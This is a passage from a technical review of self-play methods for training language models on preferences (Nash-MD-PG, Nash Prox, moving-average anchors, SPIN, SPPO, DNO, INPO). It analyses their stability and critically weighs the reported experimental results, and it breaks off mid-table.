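The benefit appears when the steps have finite size. For small τ, the longest stable step is about 2τ/(ω²(1 − α)²), so steps can be 31% longer than in plain self-play with α = 0.125, and four times as long with α = 0.5. Shortening the steps would give the same stability but slow training.

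### The deep-learning version

A language model has too many possible answers to store in a table, so Munos and colleagues also propose Nash-MD-PG, where "PG" stands for policy gradient. It uses the gradient of plain self-play but draws the second answer, y′, from the mixture. Setting α to 0 gives plain self-play, and setting it to 1 gives training against the fixed base reference.

Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step, whereas the exact algorithm solves a maximisation problem. Munos and colleagues say a more faithful version would hold the learner and the mixture fixed for several gradient steps before updating them.

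The penalty now applies to distance from the base reference π_ref instead of the mixture m, but this makes no difference for a single step. Apart from a constant, KL(π′, m) equals (1 − α) KL(π′, π) + α KL(π′, π_ref). The first term has zero gradient at π′ = π, where the step begins, so only the gradient of the base reference term remains.

The larger departure is that the user sets α to a constant, independently of η and τ. At α = 0.125, the mixture stays where the theoretical schedule would be at t = 14. The theorem does not cover a fixed α chosen this way. Even for the exact algorithm, a constant α of 0.125 with τ = 0.008 would leave a bound of about 3,900, far above the base reference's limit of 62.5. Munos and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting α decay towards zero.

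### What a constant weight does to the solution

Calandriello and colleagues show that, at any fixed point of training with a constant α, the mixture is the equilibrium of the game with a penalty of τ/(1 − α) instead of τ. The learner is the best response to that mixture under the original penalty, so it is generally not an equilibrium policy. The same holds for exact Nash-MD with a constant step size.

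In a cyclic game, this error can remain even when the penalty is almost zero. Suppose the base reference plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. With a tiny τ, the mixture settles close to one third for each move. The learner compensates for the base reference's extra rock by playing rock less than a third of the time, and its move probabilities are proportional to π_ref^(−α/(1 − α)). At α = 0.125 it plays rock 32.4% of the time and its exploitability is only 0.007. At α = 0.75 it plays rock 17.4% of the time and its exploitability is 0.12, more than twice the base reference's 0.05, so the mixture would be the better policy to deploy.

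The error depends on how cyclic the preferences are. If the chance of winning is ½ plus the difference between the two responses' scores, the learner's best response is the same against every opponent, so α has no effect on the solution.

Calandriello and colleagues propose a second method, IPO-MD, with the same fixed points. It draws both answers from the mixture and applies the Online IPO loss to them. Its gradient averages the same quantity as Nash-MD-PG's, but over answers from the mixture instead of the learner. The learner therefore trains partly on answers it would rarely write.

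### Sampling the mixture token by token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To sample from the mixture, Munos and colleagues run the learner and the base reference together. At each position, they average the two models' logits (the scores from which each model computes its token probabilities), with weight 1 − α on the learner and α on the reference. They then draw the next token from the resulting distribution and feed it to both models.

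Sampling token by token only approximates the true mixture, because the sampler rescales the probabilities at every position, by an amount that depends on the tokens so far. The true mixture is instead defined by multiplying the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling once, over all possible answers.

For example, suppose α = ½ and both models start an answer with A or B, each with probability one half. After A, both models give the same probabilities. After B, the learner continues with C 90% of the time and D 10%, while the base reference has these probabilities reversed. The token-level sampler starts with B half the time. In the true mixture, answers starting with A have a total weight of 0.5 before normalisation and those starting with B have 0.3, so B comes first 37.5% of the time.

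The true mixture gives less probability to openings after which the two models disagree, whereas the sampler chooses each token without accounting for later disagreement. The discrepancy can build up over a long answer. Munos and colleagues leave its analysis to future work, so the equilibrium results apply to a mixture that the experiments only approximate.

This problem does not arise when the mixture serves only as a reference model. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) studies a variant of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer human-written answers to those of its previous round. The variant adds a penalty for distance from the base model, which turns SPIN's reference into a geometric mixture of the previous round's model and the base model. The loss uses only the difference between two answers' log-probabilities under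 the reference. The rescaling factor is the same for both answers and cancels, so the loss uses the exact mixture without requiring samples from it.

Alami and colleagues tested the variant on Gemma-2B, a small open model. When the base model's weight was above 0.2, the trained model stayed so close to it that benchmark scores hardly rose from round to round, so they report results only for a weight of 0.05. Their charts for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, suggest an advantage over ordinary SPIN in the humanities and in science and technology questions. The average over six other benchmarks reached 47.6 after three rounds when the rejected answers came from the two previous models, compared with 46.7 when they came from one. Both runs used the mixture, so the comparison doesn't measure its benefit. SPIN also has no preference judge, and its target is a fixed set of human answers, so it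 is a poor test of whether a mixture prevents cycling.

Alami and colleagues also tried to sample from the true mixture. They trained a separate sampler using a generative flow network, a technique for drawing objects in proportion to a given score. They then used this sampler's answers as the rejected ones. Performance fell from the second round onwards, which they attribute to poor settings for the sampler.

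### What the mixture costs

The mixture requires no extra model in memory, because the KL penalty already uses the base reference. But it roughly doubles the computation needed to generate the opponent's answer, because both models must run at every token. For the penalty, the base reference can score the finished answer in one pass.

Tuning can take more compute than this. Calandriello and colleagues trained a model of 770 million parameters with the online methods on 16 specialised chips, at about 24 hours per 20,000 steps. A full run of 30,000 steps therefore takes roughly 580 chip-hours. They tried five penalty weights for every method, and also two values of α for the two methods with a mixture. Each of those two methods therefore had ten configurations instead of five, which added nearly 3,000 chip-hours per method.

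### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. All the policies started from the same supervised fine-tuned model, which was also the base reference. A 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on 92,820 human comparisons judged the answers during training. It agreed with human raters on up to 78% of the test pairs.

Every policy was trained for 10,000 steps, with τ = 0.008 for all the self-play methods. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, then compared summaries from each pair of policies 2,000 times, giving a 95% margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. A second evaluation used the regularised payoff from training, with 1,000 comparisons per pair and a 95% margin of error of at most 3.2 points.

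The table gives each method's win rate against plain self-play. The two moving-average opponents are slowly updated copies of the learner's parameters, and the second updates more slowly than the first.

| Opponent in training | α | PaLM 2 | Training payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.125 | 59.2% | 54.7% |
| Mixture | 0.25 | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| Mixture | 0.375 | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 49.9% | 40.6% |
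| Mixture | 0.625 | 45.1% | 24.4% |
| Mixture | 0.75 | 31.0% | 18.5% |
| Base reference | 1 | 21.1% | 8.2% |
| Moving average (0.999) | – | 44.5% | 41.8% |
| Moving average (0.9995) | – | 36.2% | 33.8% |

The policy with α = 0.125 beat every other policy in both evaluations, including one trained by ordinary RLHF, which it beat in 59.8% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2. Heavy weights on the base reference clearly did harm, but the evidence that a light weight helps is weaker. As α increases, the win rate falls from 59.2% to 50.4% and then rises to 54.5%, and the margins of error are too small to explain this irregularity. They cover only the sampling of comparisons, and Munos and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds.

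They also warn that the experiment was not meant to show that one method is better than another. They used the same settings for all the self-play methods and did not try to optimise details such as the learning rate or number of steps.

The results also do not show that cycling held self-play back. PaLM 2's comparisons of the 14 policies contain no cycle distinguishable from sampling error, so the finished policies roughly form a ranking. Nobody trained a new opponent to exploit each policy, which would have been a more direct test.

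It is unclear why the policy trained only against the base reference did badly. Munos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the preference model and to this one opponent. Overfitting should have raised its win rate against the base reference on the training payoff, since it was trained to maximise that quantity. But it won only 93.3% of the time, compared with 98.1% for self-play. A weak learning signal may explain the result better, because an opponent that nearly always loses provides little information about which answers are best.

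Both moving-average opponents produced learners that lost to the policy trained by self-play. The averaged policies did better than the learners they came from, winning 46.4% and 48.8% against the self-play policy. The linear model predicts this ordering, since a learner facing a lagging opponent can be further from equilibrium than the opponent is. Munos and colleagues offer another explanation, that averaging parameters may be a poor substitute for mixing the policies themselves.

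### A comparison with tuning and repeated seeds

Calandriello and colleagues later tuned each method separately and repeated the best setting with three seeds. They used policies of the same architecture and size class, but trained and compared them on news articles instead of Reddit posts. They used PaLM 2 to compare every pair of seeds on 2,000 prompts.

Online IPO, which has the same expected gradient as plain self-play, beat Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time (standard deviation 3.0 points across pairs of seeds). This result does not isolate the effect of the mixture, because Online IPO also learns from both answers in each pair. IPO-MD is a closer comparison, since it uses the same loss as Online IPO and differs only in where the answers come from. Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time (standard deviation 2.4 points), so the mixture made no detectable difference to summary quality once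 both methods were tuned.

Across all pairs of methods other than RLHF, the standard deviations between seeds ranged from 2.0 to 4.1 points. If the earlier TL;DR runs varied by a similar amount, the win rates of 50.4% and 54.5% could easily be due to chance. The 59.2% win rate is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the best of six settings, each trained once.

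## Moving averages of parameters as opponent or anchor

A geometric mixture combines the learner with a fixed model. An exponential moving average (EMA) combines the learner with its own past. It is a second set of parameters, θ̄, that moves a fraction ρ of the way towards the learner's parameters θ after each update:

θ̄ ← (1 − ρ) θ̄ + ρ θ.

The lag, or average age of the parameters in the mix, is (1 − ρ)/ρ steps, which is 999 steps at ρ = 0.001. Developers can use the average as the learner's opponent, as the anchor of a KL penalty, or as the model they deploy after training. Only the first two uses feed the average back into training.

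### The average as opponent

Nash-EMA-PG, from Munos and colleagues, changes fictitious play in three ways. It replaces the exact best response with a single gradient step, which includes the usual penalty for moving away from the base reference. It weights past policies exponentially, favouring recent ones, instead of uniformly. It also replaces the mixture of past policies with a single network whose parameters are an average of theirs. The update is the same as in plain self-play, except that the second answer, y′, comes from the averaged network.

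The published formula for the average appears to contain a misprint. Munos and colleagues call the definition recursive, but the formula is a weighted sum of the learner's current parameters and the initial ones, instead of the current parameters and the previous average. With their weight of 0.999 on the initial parameters, the averaged network would stay almost identical to the initial model, yet it beat that model in 97.7% of comparisons. The recursion at the start of this section fits the results, with ρ = 0.001 and ρ = 0.0005 for the two reported runs. In that recursion, ρ = 1 gives plain self-play and ρ = 0 gives training against the fixed initial model.

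Averaging parameters is different from averaging policies. If a policy is a table of logits, averaging its parameters produces the normalised geometric mean of the past policies, whereas fictitious play needs the arithmetic mean. Suppose one past policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.900, 0.001 and 0.099, and another swaps the probabilities of A and B. A mixture of these policies chooses C 9.9% of the time. The policy with averaged logits chooses C 62% of the time, because C is the only answer to which both policies give a substantial probability.

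No such simple formula exists for a neural network, but a Taylor expansion shows when the approximation is good. The first-order differences between the past policies and the averaged network cancel, leaving an error that grows with the square of the spread of the past parameters. The averaged network is therefore close to the true mixture when the learner has moved little within the averaging window. But it is then also close to the current learner, so it provides little of the variety that fictitious play relies on.

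In the linear model, delay made a lagging opponent destabilising, and even a perfect average would keep that delay. In the summarisation experiment, both learners that trained against an average lost to plain self-play. Either the delay or the approximation could be responsible.

### How strong a penalty plain self-play needs

Tiapkin and colleagues use the moving average as an anchor. They first analyse plain self-play to find out which problems a second anchor would have to fix. They measure progress by regularised exploitability, the most an opponent can gain against the learner when the payoff includes the KL penalties.

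Their theorem uses three constants. L limits how quickly the gradient changes, and G limits how far the policy moves when the parameters change by a given amount. The third, μ, is a lower limit on the gradient: its squared length must be at least 2μ times the regularised exploitability, apart from an approximation error. This prevents the learner from stalling at a policy that an opponent can still exploit. The theorem then requires

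τμ ≥ G².

With exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2L), each update multiplies the regularised exploitability by at most 1 − μ/(4L), down to the floor set by the approximation error. With sampled answers, the bound after t updates is, up to logarithmic factors and the same kind of floor, of the order of

L²/(μ²t²) + LM²/(μt²) + G²M²/(τμt),

where M is the value at which the algorithm clips its noisy estimates. The first two terms also appear when a learner descends a fixed objective. The third term arises because the best response moves, and it shrinks only as 1/t.

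This term comes from updating the opponent. Suppose the learner takes one step that improves it against a frozen opponent. The new learner then becomes the opponent, which changes the best response. This can raise the exploitability again by up to half the product of the distance the learner moved and the distance between the new learner and its best response. If E is the regularised exploitability, the second distance is at most √(2E/τ). When the penalty is weak, the best response can be far from the learner, so a small step can undo much of its own gain. The condition on τ keeps the gain larger than the loss. Sampling noise makes the moving response harder to control, and the proof also needs a batch size that grows in proportion to t.

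The condition can be extremely demanding. With the explicit constants that Tiapkin and colleagues give for a table of logits, it requires a τ of about 13 in rock, paper, scissors with a uniform base reference. Win rates differ by at most one, so at that strength the equilibrium of any three-answer game with a uniform base reference would make no answer more than about 8% more likely than another. The guarantee then covers only training that barely changes the model. Yet in the linear analysis, the same game was locally stable at τ = 0.01 with short enough steps, so the condition, though sufficient for convergence, is far stronger than this game needs.

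### A second anchor that follows the learner

If the penalty towards the base reference is too weak, a second penalty can compensate. The proximal-point method, which dates from the 1970s, adds a penalty towards the previous solution and repeats the process, so the extra penalty does not bias the final answer.

The outer loop starts from π₀ = π_ref. At outer step k it freezes the current policy as π_k and looks for the equilibrium of a game in which each player pays

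τ KL(π, π_ref) + λ KL(π, π_k).

The equilibrium becomes π_{k+1}. Within this game, the opponent remains the current learner, and only the anchor lags. Apart from a constant, the two penalties equal a single penalty of weight τ + λ towards

π̃_k ∝ π_ref^α · π_k^(1 − α), with α = τ/(τ + λ).

The combined anchor is therefore a geometric mixture of the base reference and the previous policy. This helps the proof because each inner problem is an ordinary preference game with a stronger penalty, so the theorem about plain self-play applies.

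Nash-MD also uses a geometric mixture, but with a constant weight it ends at a policy that is generally not an equilibrium. The proximal method avoids this bias because its policy never plays against the mixture. Once π_{k+1} equals π_k, the penalty of weight λ has no gradient, and the policy is the equilibrium of the original game, which has only the penalty of weight τ. To solve the unregularised game, COMAL runs a similar loop without the τ penalty.

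An approximate solution of each inner game is enough. If ε measures how far each solution falls short, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that

KL(π*, π_k) ≤ (1 + τ/(2λ))^(−k) KL(π*, π₀) + 2ε/τ².

At λ = 10τ, the first term shrinks by at least 4.8% per outer step and halves within 15 steps. A larger λ makes each inner game easier to solve but increases the number of games.

The actual speed depends on how cyclic the preferences are. If each answer has a score and the chance that one beats another is ½ plus the difference in their scores, an exact outer step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium, in log-probabilities, by λ/(τ + λ), which is 10/11 at λ = 10τ. In rock, paper, scissors with τ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the linear model gives a factor of 0.32 per outer step. The anchor therefore slows training only slightly in a strongly cyclic game, and most when the preferences form a ranking, where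 self-play has no cycle to suppress.

With the outer loop, Tiapkin and colleagues no longer need a minimum τ. They prove that the last policy converges with high probability for any positive τ up to 1. This takes the same order of samples as plain self-play with a strong penalty. For a table of logits without prompts, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons. With prompts and a more general policy, it takes about 1/ε⁴, so halving the error requires 16 times as many comparisons.

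These orders omit constants that can be enormous. For rock, paper, scissors with a uniform base reference, τ = 0.01 and a policy parameterised by a table of logits, the constants give a λ of about 6 × 10¹³⁰, at which the outer loop would hardly move. They are this large because the proof has to allow for policies that have drifted extremely far from the base reference. The proof's other setting requires only a moderate λ, but it assumes that every change of parameters has an appreciable effect on the policy, which is not true of a network with redundant parameters. The theorem shows that a second anchor can replace a strong base penalty, but it gives no practical value for λ.

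### Nash Prox

Nash Prox is the version for neural networks. It keeps three models: the learner π, the base reference π_ref and a slow anchor π_slow. For each answer it computes a weighted average of two log-ratios,

ℓ(y) = [τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log(π(y | x) / π_slow(y | x))] / (τ + λ),

and it minimises the average of

[ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − (P(y ≻ y′ | x) − ½) / (τ + λ)]²

over pairs of answers sampled from the current learner. The difference ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) is how much more the learner favours y over y′ than the combined anchor does. The last term is the target for that difference. Nash Prox is thus Online IPO with the combined anchor in place of the base reference and with a larger total weight.

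The total weight makes the targets much smaller. Suppose the judge prefers y to y′ with probability 0.6. With τ = 0.01 and no slow anchor, the target is 10, so the learner should favour y over y′ about 22,000 times as strongly as the base reference does. Adding a slow anchor with λ = 0.1 reduces the target to 0.91, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.5. The learner can still move far from the base reference, but in stages, as the anchor follows it.

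In the theoretical algorithm, the anchor is a frozen copy that changes only when the inner game is nearly solved. Nash Prox instead updates the anchor after every step as an EMA of the learner's parameters, and about 1/ρ steps count as one outer step. Tiapkin and colleagues borrowed this choice from deep reinforcement learning, and soft updates also did better than hard copies in their synthetic game. The convergence proof does not cover the EMA, but there is some support from the linear model, where an averaged anchor with a current opponent was stable for every positive λ and ρ.

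They also found it useful to update the average more slowly as training progressed, with ρ = 1/(ct + 1) at step t. Under this schedule, the lag soon settles at about c/(1 + c) of the steps taken so far. With c = 0.1, that is around 9%, or roughly 230 steps at the end of a 2,500-step run. With c = 1, the average would weight all past parameters equally, as fictitious play weights past policies.

### Tests on synthetic games

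The first test with a neural network uses a synthetic game with 100 possible answers. Each prompt is a random 2 × 2 matrix of Gaussian numbers, which determines the chance that each answer beats any other. No set of scores can represent these preferences. The policy is a small network with 128 hidden units per layer, and the base reference is uniform, with τ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with 25 random seeds and chose the learning rate separately for each method. Nash Prox, with c = 0.3, reached lower regularised exploitability than Online IPO, Nash-MD, Online DPO and an extragradient method. Online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which assumes that scores can explain the preferences, diverged. Exploitability is better evidence than a win rate because it directly measures the distance from the goal.

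Exploitability rose at times during training with every rival method, which Tiapkin and colleagues call a direct demonstration that the condition on τ is necessary. This claim is too strong for the evidence, because exploitability also rose at times with Nash Prox in rock, paper, scissors. The synthetic results show that the slow anchor helped at τ = 0.01, but they do not identify a threshold below which plain self-play fails.

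In the smaller game, with τ = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and a base reference that strongly favours one move, both Nash Prox and the extragradient method followed steadier paths than Online IPO. The extragradient method did better early in training and Nash Prox later. The anchor made the equivalent of only ten full updates over the whole run, but ten exact outer steps would still be ample under the linear model's estimate of a factor of 0.32 per step.

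### The Gemma experiment

For the language-model test, Tiapkin and colleagues started from Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it on about 80,200 prompts for roughly 2,505 updates, using small low-rank adapters instead of changing all the weights. A preference model based on Gemma-2-2B judged the answers during training. The larger Gemma-3-27B judged the final comparisons, with each pair presented in both orders. The table gives the row method's win rate against the column method.

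| Method | Starting model | Online DPO | Online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |

The 99.9% confidence intervals for comparisons among the three trained models are ±1.7 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either of Nash Prox's wins. But these intervals account only for variation in the sampled answers and verdicts. The results come from one selected configuration per method, and no repeat runs are reported. In the tuned summarisation experiment by Calandriello and colleagues, results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of two to four points. Nash Prox's 6.3-point lead over Online IPO is larger than that, but its 3.4-point lead over Online DPO is within that range.

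The judge's verdict also changed with the order of the answers on about 40% of pairs, which Tiapkin and colleagues dropped. Counting them as ties would reduce the win rates to about 53.8% and 52.1%. Tuning may also have favoured Nash Prox. Its grid included three averaging schedules, which made 27 configurations instead of nine, and the same judge was used to select the best configuration and to run the final test.

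In tuning, both rival methods did best with a base-reference penalty of τ = 0.01, while Nash Prox did best with τ = 0.001 and a slow-anchor penalty of λ = 0.01. The total weights are almost equal, at 0.010 and 0.011, so the methods restrained individual updates to a similar degree. But about 91% of Nash Prox's weight was on an anchor that moves, and its penalty for departing from the base reference was only a tenth as strong as the rivals'. Both rivals did worse with τ = 0.001. This pattern fits the theory, in which the slow anchor makes a weak base penalty workable.

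The comparison does not show whether Nash Prox won because it suppressed cycling or because it could move further from the starting model without becoming unstable. The three trained models do not form a cycle, and nobody trained an opponent to exploit them. Tiapkin and colleagues also left out the other main stabilised methods, Nash-MD and the extragradient method, because the existing implementations would have needed on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. For Nash-MD, most of that time would have gone to sampling the geometric mixture.

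Nash Prox took about 11 hours on two GPUs, with a third running the judge. The slow anchor only scores finished answers and needs no gradients. With low-rank adapters, it adds negligible memory.

### A moving anchor without an opponent

An EMA anchor can also help when no game is involved. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) studied ordinary reward-based training, in which the model earns a reward for answering a question correctly, with no opponent or preference judge. They started from GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

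Zhang and Ba replace the fixed base reference with an EMA, whereas Nash Prox keeps that reference and adds a slowly updated anchor. Zhang and Ba's method therefore needs no extra model in memory, but nothing continues to pull the learner towards its starting point.

They analyse the gap δ between the learner's parameters and the average. Near the average, the penalty pulls back in proportion to δ. Suppose the reward gradient g stays constant, the step size is η, and f measures how sensitive the policy is to the parameter in question. The gap then follows

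δ ← (1 − ρ − ηλf) δ + ηg.

It settles if ηλf is below 2 − ρ in the most sensitive direction, though it oscillates as it settles if ηλf is between 1 − ρ and 2 − ρ. Above 2 − ρ, the penalty overcorrects by more at every step.

The same equation shows how a moving anchor differs from a fixed one. Once the gap has settled, the learner advances by

ηg · ρ / (ρ + ηλf)

at each step. With a fixed anchor, ρ is zero and the learner eventually stops at the point where the pull balances the reward. With a moving anchor it keeps going, but more slowly in the directions to which the policy is most sensitive. The anchor acts as a brake on the speed of change instead of a limit on its extent.

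This analysis does not carry over directly to self-play because it assumes a nearly constant gradient, while in a cyclic game the gradient changes direction as the policy moves. The stability condition limits how strong the penalty can be for a given step size and is unrelated to cycling.

In the main experiment, Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with the help of a search engine. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 31.2% with GRPO. Changing only the anchor raised it to 34.8%, with a gain on every set. Also changing how the penalty is computed raised it to 42.3%. The new penalty computes the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and samples only the rest, instead of estimating it from one sampled token at each position. The moving anchor alone therefore accounts for less than four points of the total improvement of about 11.

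A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics averaged 52.8% over six tests, compared with 50.3% with GRPO. It also did better when it had 16 attempts at each problem, which suggests that the higher accuracy did not come from narrowing the range of answers. Zhang and Ba credit the anchor with this gain when discussing the experiment, but in the abstract they attribute it to both changes, so the result does not isolate the anchor's effect.

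The form of the penalty mattered more than the anchor. WARP, an earlier method that also uses an EMA anchor, reached only 10.6% on the search task. It penalises the log-ratio of a whole answer, so each token is penalised for the divergence of every later token. Zhang and Ba instead penalise each token only for its own divergence, and argue that this suits long chains of reasoning better. Nash Prox also uses log-ratios of whole answers. Its test capped answers at 256 tokens, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on much longer ones.

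These results support using a moving anchor in language-model training generally. They also make the Nash Prox result harder to interpret, because if an EMA anchor helps when there is no opponent, its success in self-play may not come from damping a cycle.

### Averaging only the deployed model

A developer can also train by plain self-play, keep a moving average of the parameters, and deploy the average. The learner never plays against the average and is never penalised for moving away from it. In the linear model, when the learner circles an equilibrium, its average circles much closer to it, so deploying the average could help even if training never converges.

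*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) is the clearest example. Generals.io is an online real-time strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map and tries to capture the other's base. Straka and colleagues trained a network of about 15 million parameters to play it, always against the current policy. An entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards uniform play, discouraged the policy from settling too early on narrow strategies. They used no penalty towards the previous policy, and training remained stable.

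The agent played using an EMA of its trained parameters, which was consistently stronger in tests than the final policy. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial on the public two-player ladder. It also beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. These results reflect the whole system and do not isolate the effect of averaging, but they show that plain self-play can produce a very strong policy in a large game without a slow opponent or anchor.

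Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging evens out sudden shifts in the policy between training rounds. Averaging reduces random errors as well as circling, so a stronger averaged model does not prove that the learner was circling. If the errors were independent from step to step, an average with ρ = 0.001 would cut their variance by a factor of about 2,000. In practice, successive parameters are strongly correlated, so the reduction is smaller.

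The language-model evidence is mixed. In the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, the average with ρ = 0.0005 beat its own learner in 65.9% of comparisons. The average with ρ = 0.001 won 48.0%, which is within the margin of error of a tie. Each learner had been trained against the average it later faced, which puts the average at a disadvantage that it would not have in the Generals.io design.

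Averaging also introduces a lag while the learner is improving. If the learner's parameters move steadily in one direction, the average trails them by the distance covered in (1 − ρ)/ρ steps. A second average, taken over the first, trails by about twice as much, so doubling the first average and subtracting the second cancels the lag. But for small ρ, the corrected average has two and a half times as much variance from independent noise as the plain average, and in a cyclic game it traces a circle with twice the radius. The correction is most useful while the learner is making steady progress, and a plain average is better once the learner mainly fluctuates or circles.

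## Periodic copies: frozen opponents and reference resets

A periodic copy stays fixed for K steps and then takes on the learner's current parameters, whereas a moving average shifts slightly toward the learner at every step. Several of the best-known self-play methods for language models use periodic copies, partly because a frozen model lets developers generate and judge answers in large batches.

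### One round of training

Each round starts by freezing a copy of the current model. The frozen copy writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge rates or compares them. The learner, which starts out identical to the copy, trains on these judgments and is then copied for the next round.

In Tsai and colleagues' re-implementation of DNO, a round covered about 21,000 prompts. Writing the answers took three to four hours on four GPUs, rating them took about two hours, and training took six to eight hours. The drawback of batching is that the learner moves away from the copy during the round, so by the end it is training on answers it might no longer write.

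SPIN, SPPO, DNO and INPO all use the copy as both opponent and anchor. They differ in what they compare the copy's answers with and in whether they still use the original base reference.

| Method | The copy's answers compete with | Base reference kept after round one | Where exact rounds lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Human-written answers, which always win | No | The distribution of human answers |
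| SPPO | Each other | No | An equilibrium, but only for the average policy |
| DNO | Each other and a stronger model's answers | No | An equilibrium, but only for the average policy |
| INPO | Each other | Yes, with weight τ | The regularised equilibrium, if λ is large enough |

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN. The model learns to prefer human answers to those of a frozen copy of itself, and is penalised for moving away from that copy. The training signal disappears once the copy's answers read like the human ones. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2.

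SPPO uses a judge instead. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, estimate each answer's win rate against the copy, π_k. They then fit the learner so that

log( π(y | x) / π_k(y | x) ) ≈ [ P(y ≻ π_k | x) − ½ ] / λ.

An answer that beats the copy half the time keeps its probability, and answers that win more often gain probability. The exact update would subtract a normalising constant that depends on the prompt, but computing that constant would require a sum over all possible answers, so Wu and colleagues use a fixed ½ instead.

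*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) aims at the same update but fits differences between pairs of answers, so the constant cancels. In the practical version, GPT-4 rates the copy's answers and one answer of its own. The learner then trains with the DPO loss, using only pairs whose ratings clearly differ.

INPO adds a second penalty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, hold the learner to the copy with weight λ and to the base reference with weight τ. The exact result of a round is

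π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τ/(τ + λ)) · π_k(y)^(λ/(τ + λ)) · exp( P(y ≻ π_k) / (τ + λ) ).

Setting τ to zero gives the update of SPPO and DNO.

The papers on all three judge-based methods report large gains on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this test, a language model judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and a length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The best length-controlled scores were 38.8% for SPPO, 33% for DNO and 42.6% for INPO. The methods started from different models and used different judges in training, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

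### What a reset does to the penalty

Replacing the anchor with the current learner is called a reference reset. Its effect is easiest to see when the reward never changes. Suppose training maximises the average reward r(y) minus a penalty of weight τ for moving away from the base reference. The exact solution is

π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/τ ).

Now make π₁ the anchor and solve the same problem again with the same weight. The solution is π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/τ), which is π_ref · exp(2r/τ) once the first result is substituted. After k rounds,

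π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k·r(y)/τ ).

A single round with a penalty of τ/k would have produced the same policy. Each reset therefore weakens the pull towards the base reference, even though the penalty weight in the training code stays the same.

For example, suppose the base reference gives a good answer 1% of the time, this answer's reward is 0.2 higher than that of every alternative, and τ = 0.1. Each round multiplies the odds of the good answer by e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises to 7% after one round, 36% after two, 80% after three and 97% after four. With a fixed reference, the probability would stop at 7%. The third policy's divergence from the base reference is 3.2, but the penalty in that round covers only its divergence from the second policy, which is 0.42.

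The same calculation applies to offline training, where the preference data never change. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* presents TR-DPO, which updates DPO's reference model during this training. A hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the learner at intervals, and a soft update blends the learner's parameters into the reference. Offline training has no opponent that could become outdated, so in the exact case the updates only relax the penalty.

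In self-play the reward does change, because it is the win rate against the latest copy. Multiplying out k rounds of SPPO or DNO gives

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( (k/λ) · P(y ≻ π̄) ),

where π̄ is the uniform mixture of all the copies so far. The last policy is thus the best response to this mixture under a penalty of λ/k towards the base reference. Nash-MD also ends at a best response to a mixture of past opponents, but there the penalty stays at τ. Here it fades as the rounds go on.

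If each answer has a score, and its chance of beating another answer is ½ plus the difference between their scores, then changing the opponent shifts every answer's win rate by the same amount. The result for a fixed reward therefore holds exactly, and the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

With cyclic preferences, each round is the multiplicative-weights update from the first rock, paper, scissors example, with η = 1/λ. Exact SPPO with λ = 0.5 would therefore produce the outward drift seen in that run at η = 2. *COMAL* repeats the test with a less symmetrical cycle, in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. SPPO and iterated IPO circled the equilibrium, while iterated DPO jumped between policies that gave almost all their probability to one answer.

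Rosset and colleagues prove that after each exact round of DNO, the new policy beats the old one with probability at least ½ + λ KL(π_{k+1}, π_k), in the notation used here. This guarantee does not rule out cycling. In rock, paper, scissors, each policy can beat its predecessor while all of them become easier to exploit. A rising win rate against the previous round is therefore weak evidence that training is approaching an equilibrium.

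### Freezing the opponent or only the anchor

The linear model separates the effects of the two frozen roles. Let x_k be the copy's deviation from equilibrium at the start of a round and ω the speed of rotation. If the opponent and the anchor both stay frozen and the learner trains to completion, the round ends at

x_{k+1} = (1 + iω/λ) x_k.

The deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + ω²/λ²). Stopping the round early makes the factor smaller but never brings it below one.

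If only the anchor stays frozen and the opponent is always the current learner, the round ends where the rotation balances the pull of the anchor, iωx_{k+1} = λ(x_{k+1} − x_k). This gives

x_{k+1} = x_k / (1 − iω/λ),

and the deviation shrinks by exactly the factor by which it grew before. The next table gives the change per round in rock, paper, scissors.

| Anchor weight λ | Opponent and anchor frozen | Only the anchor frozen |
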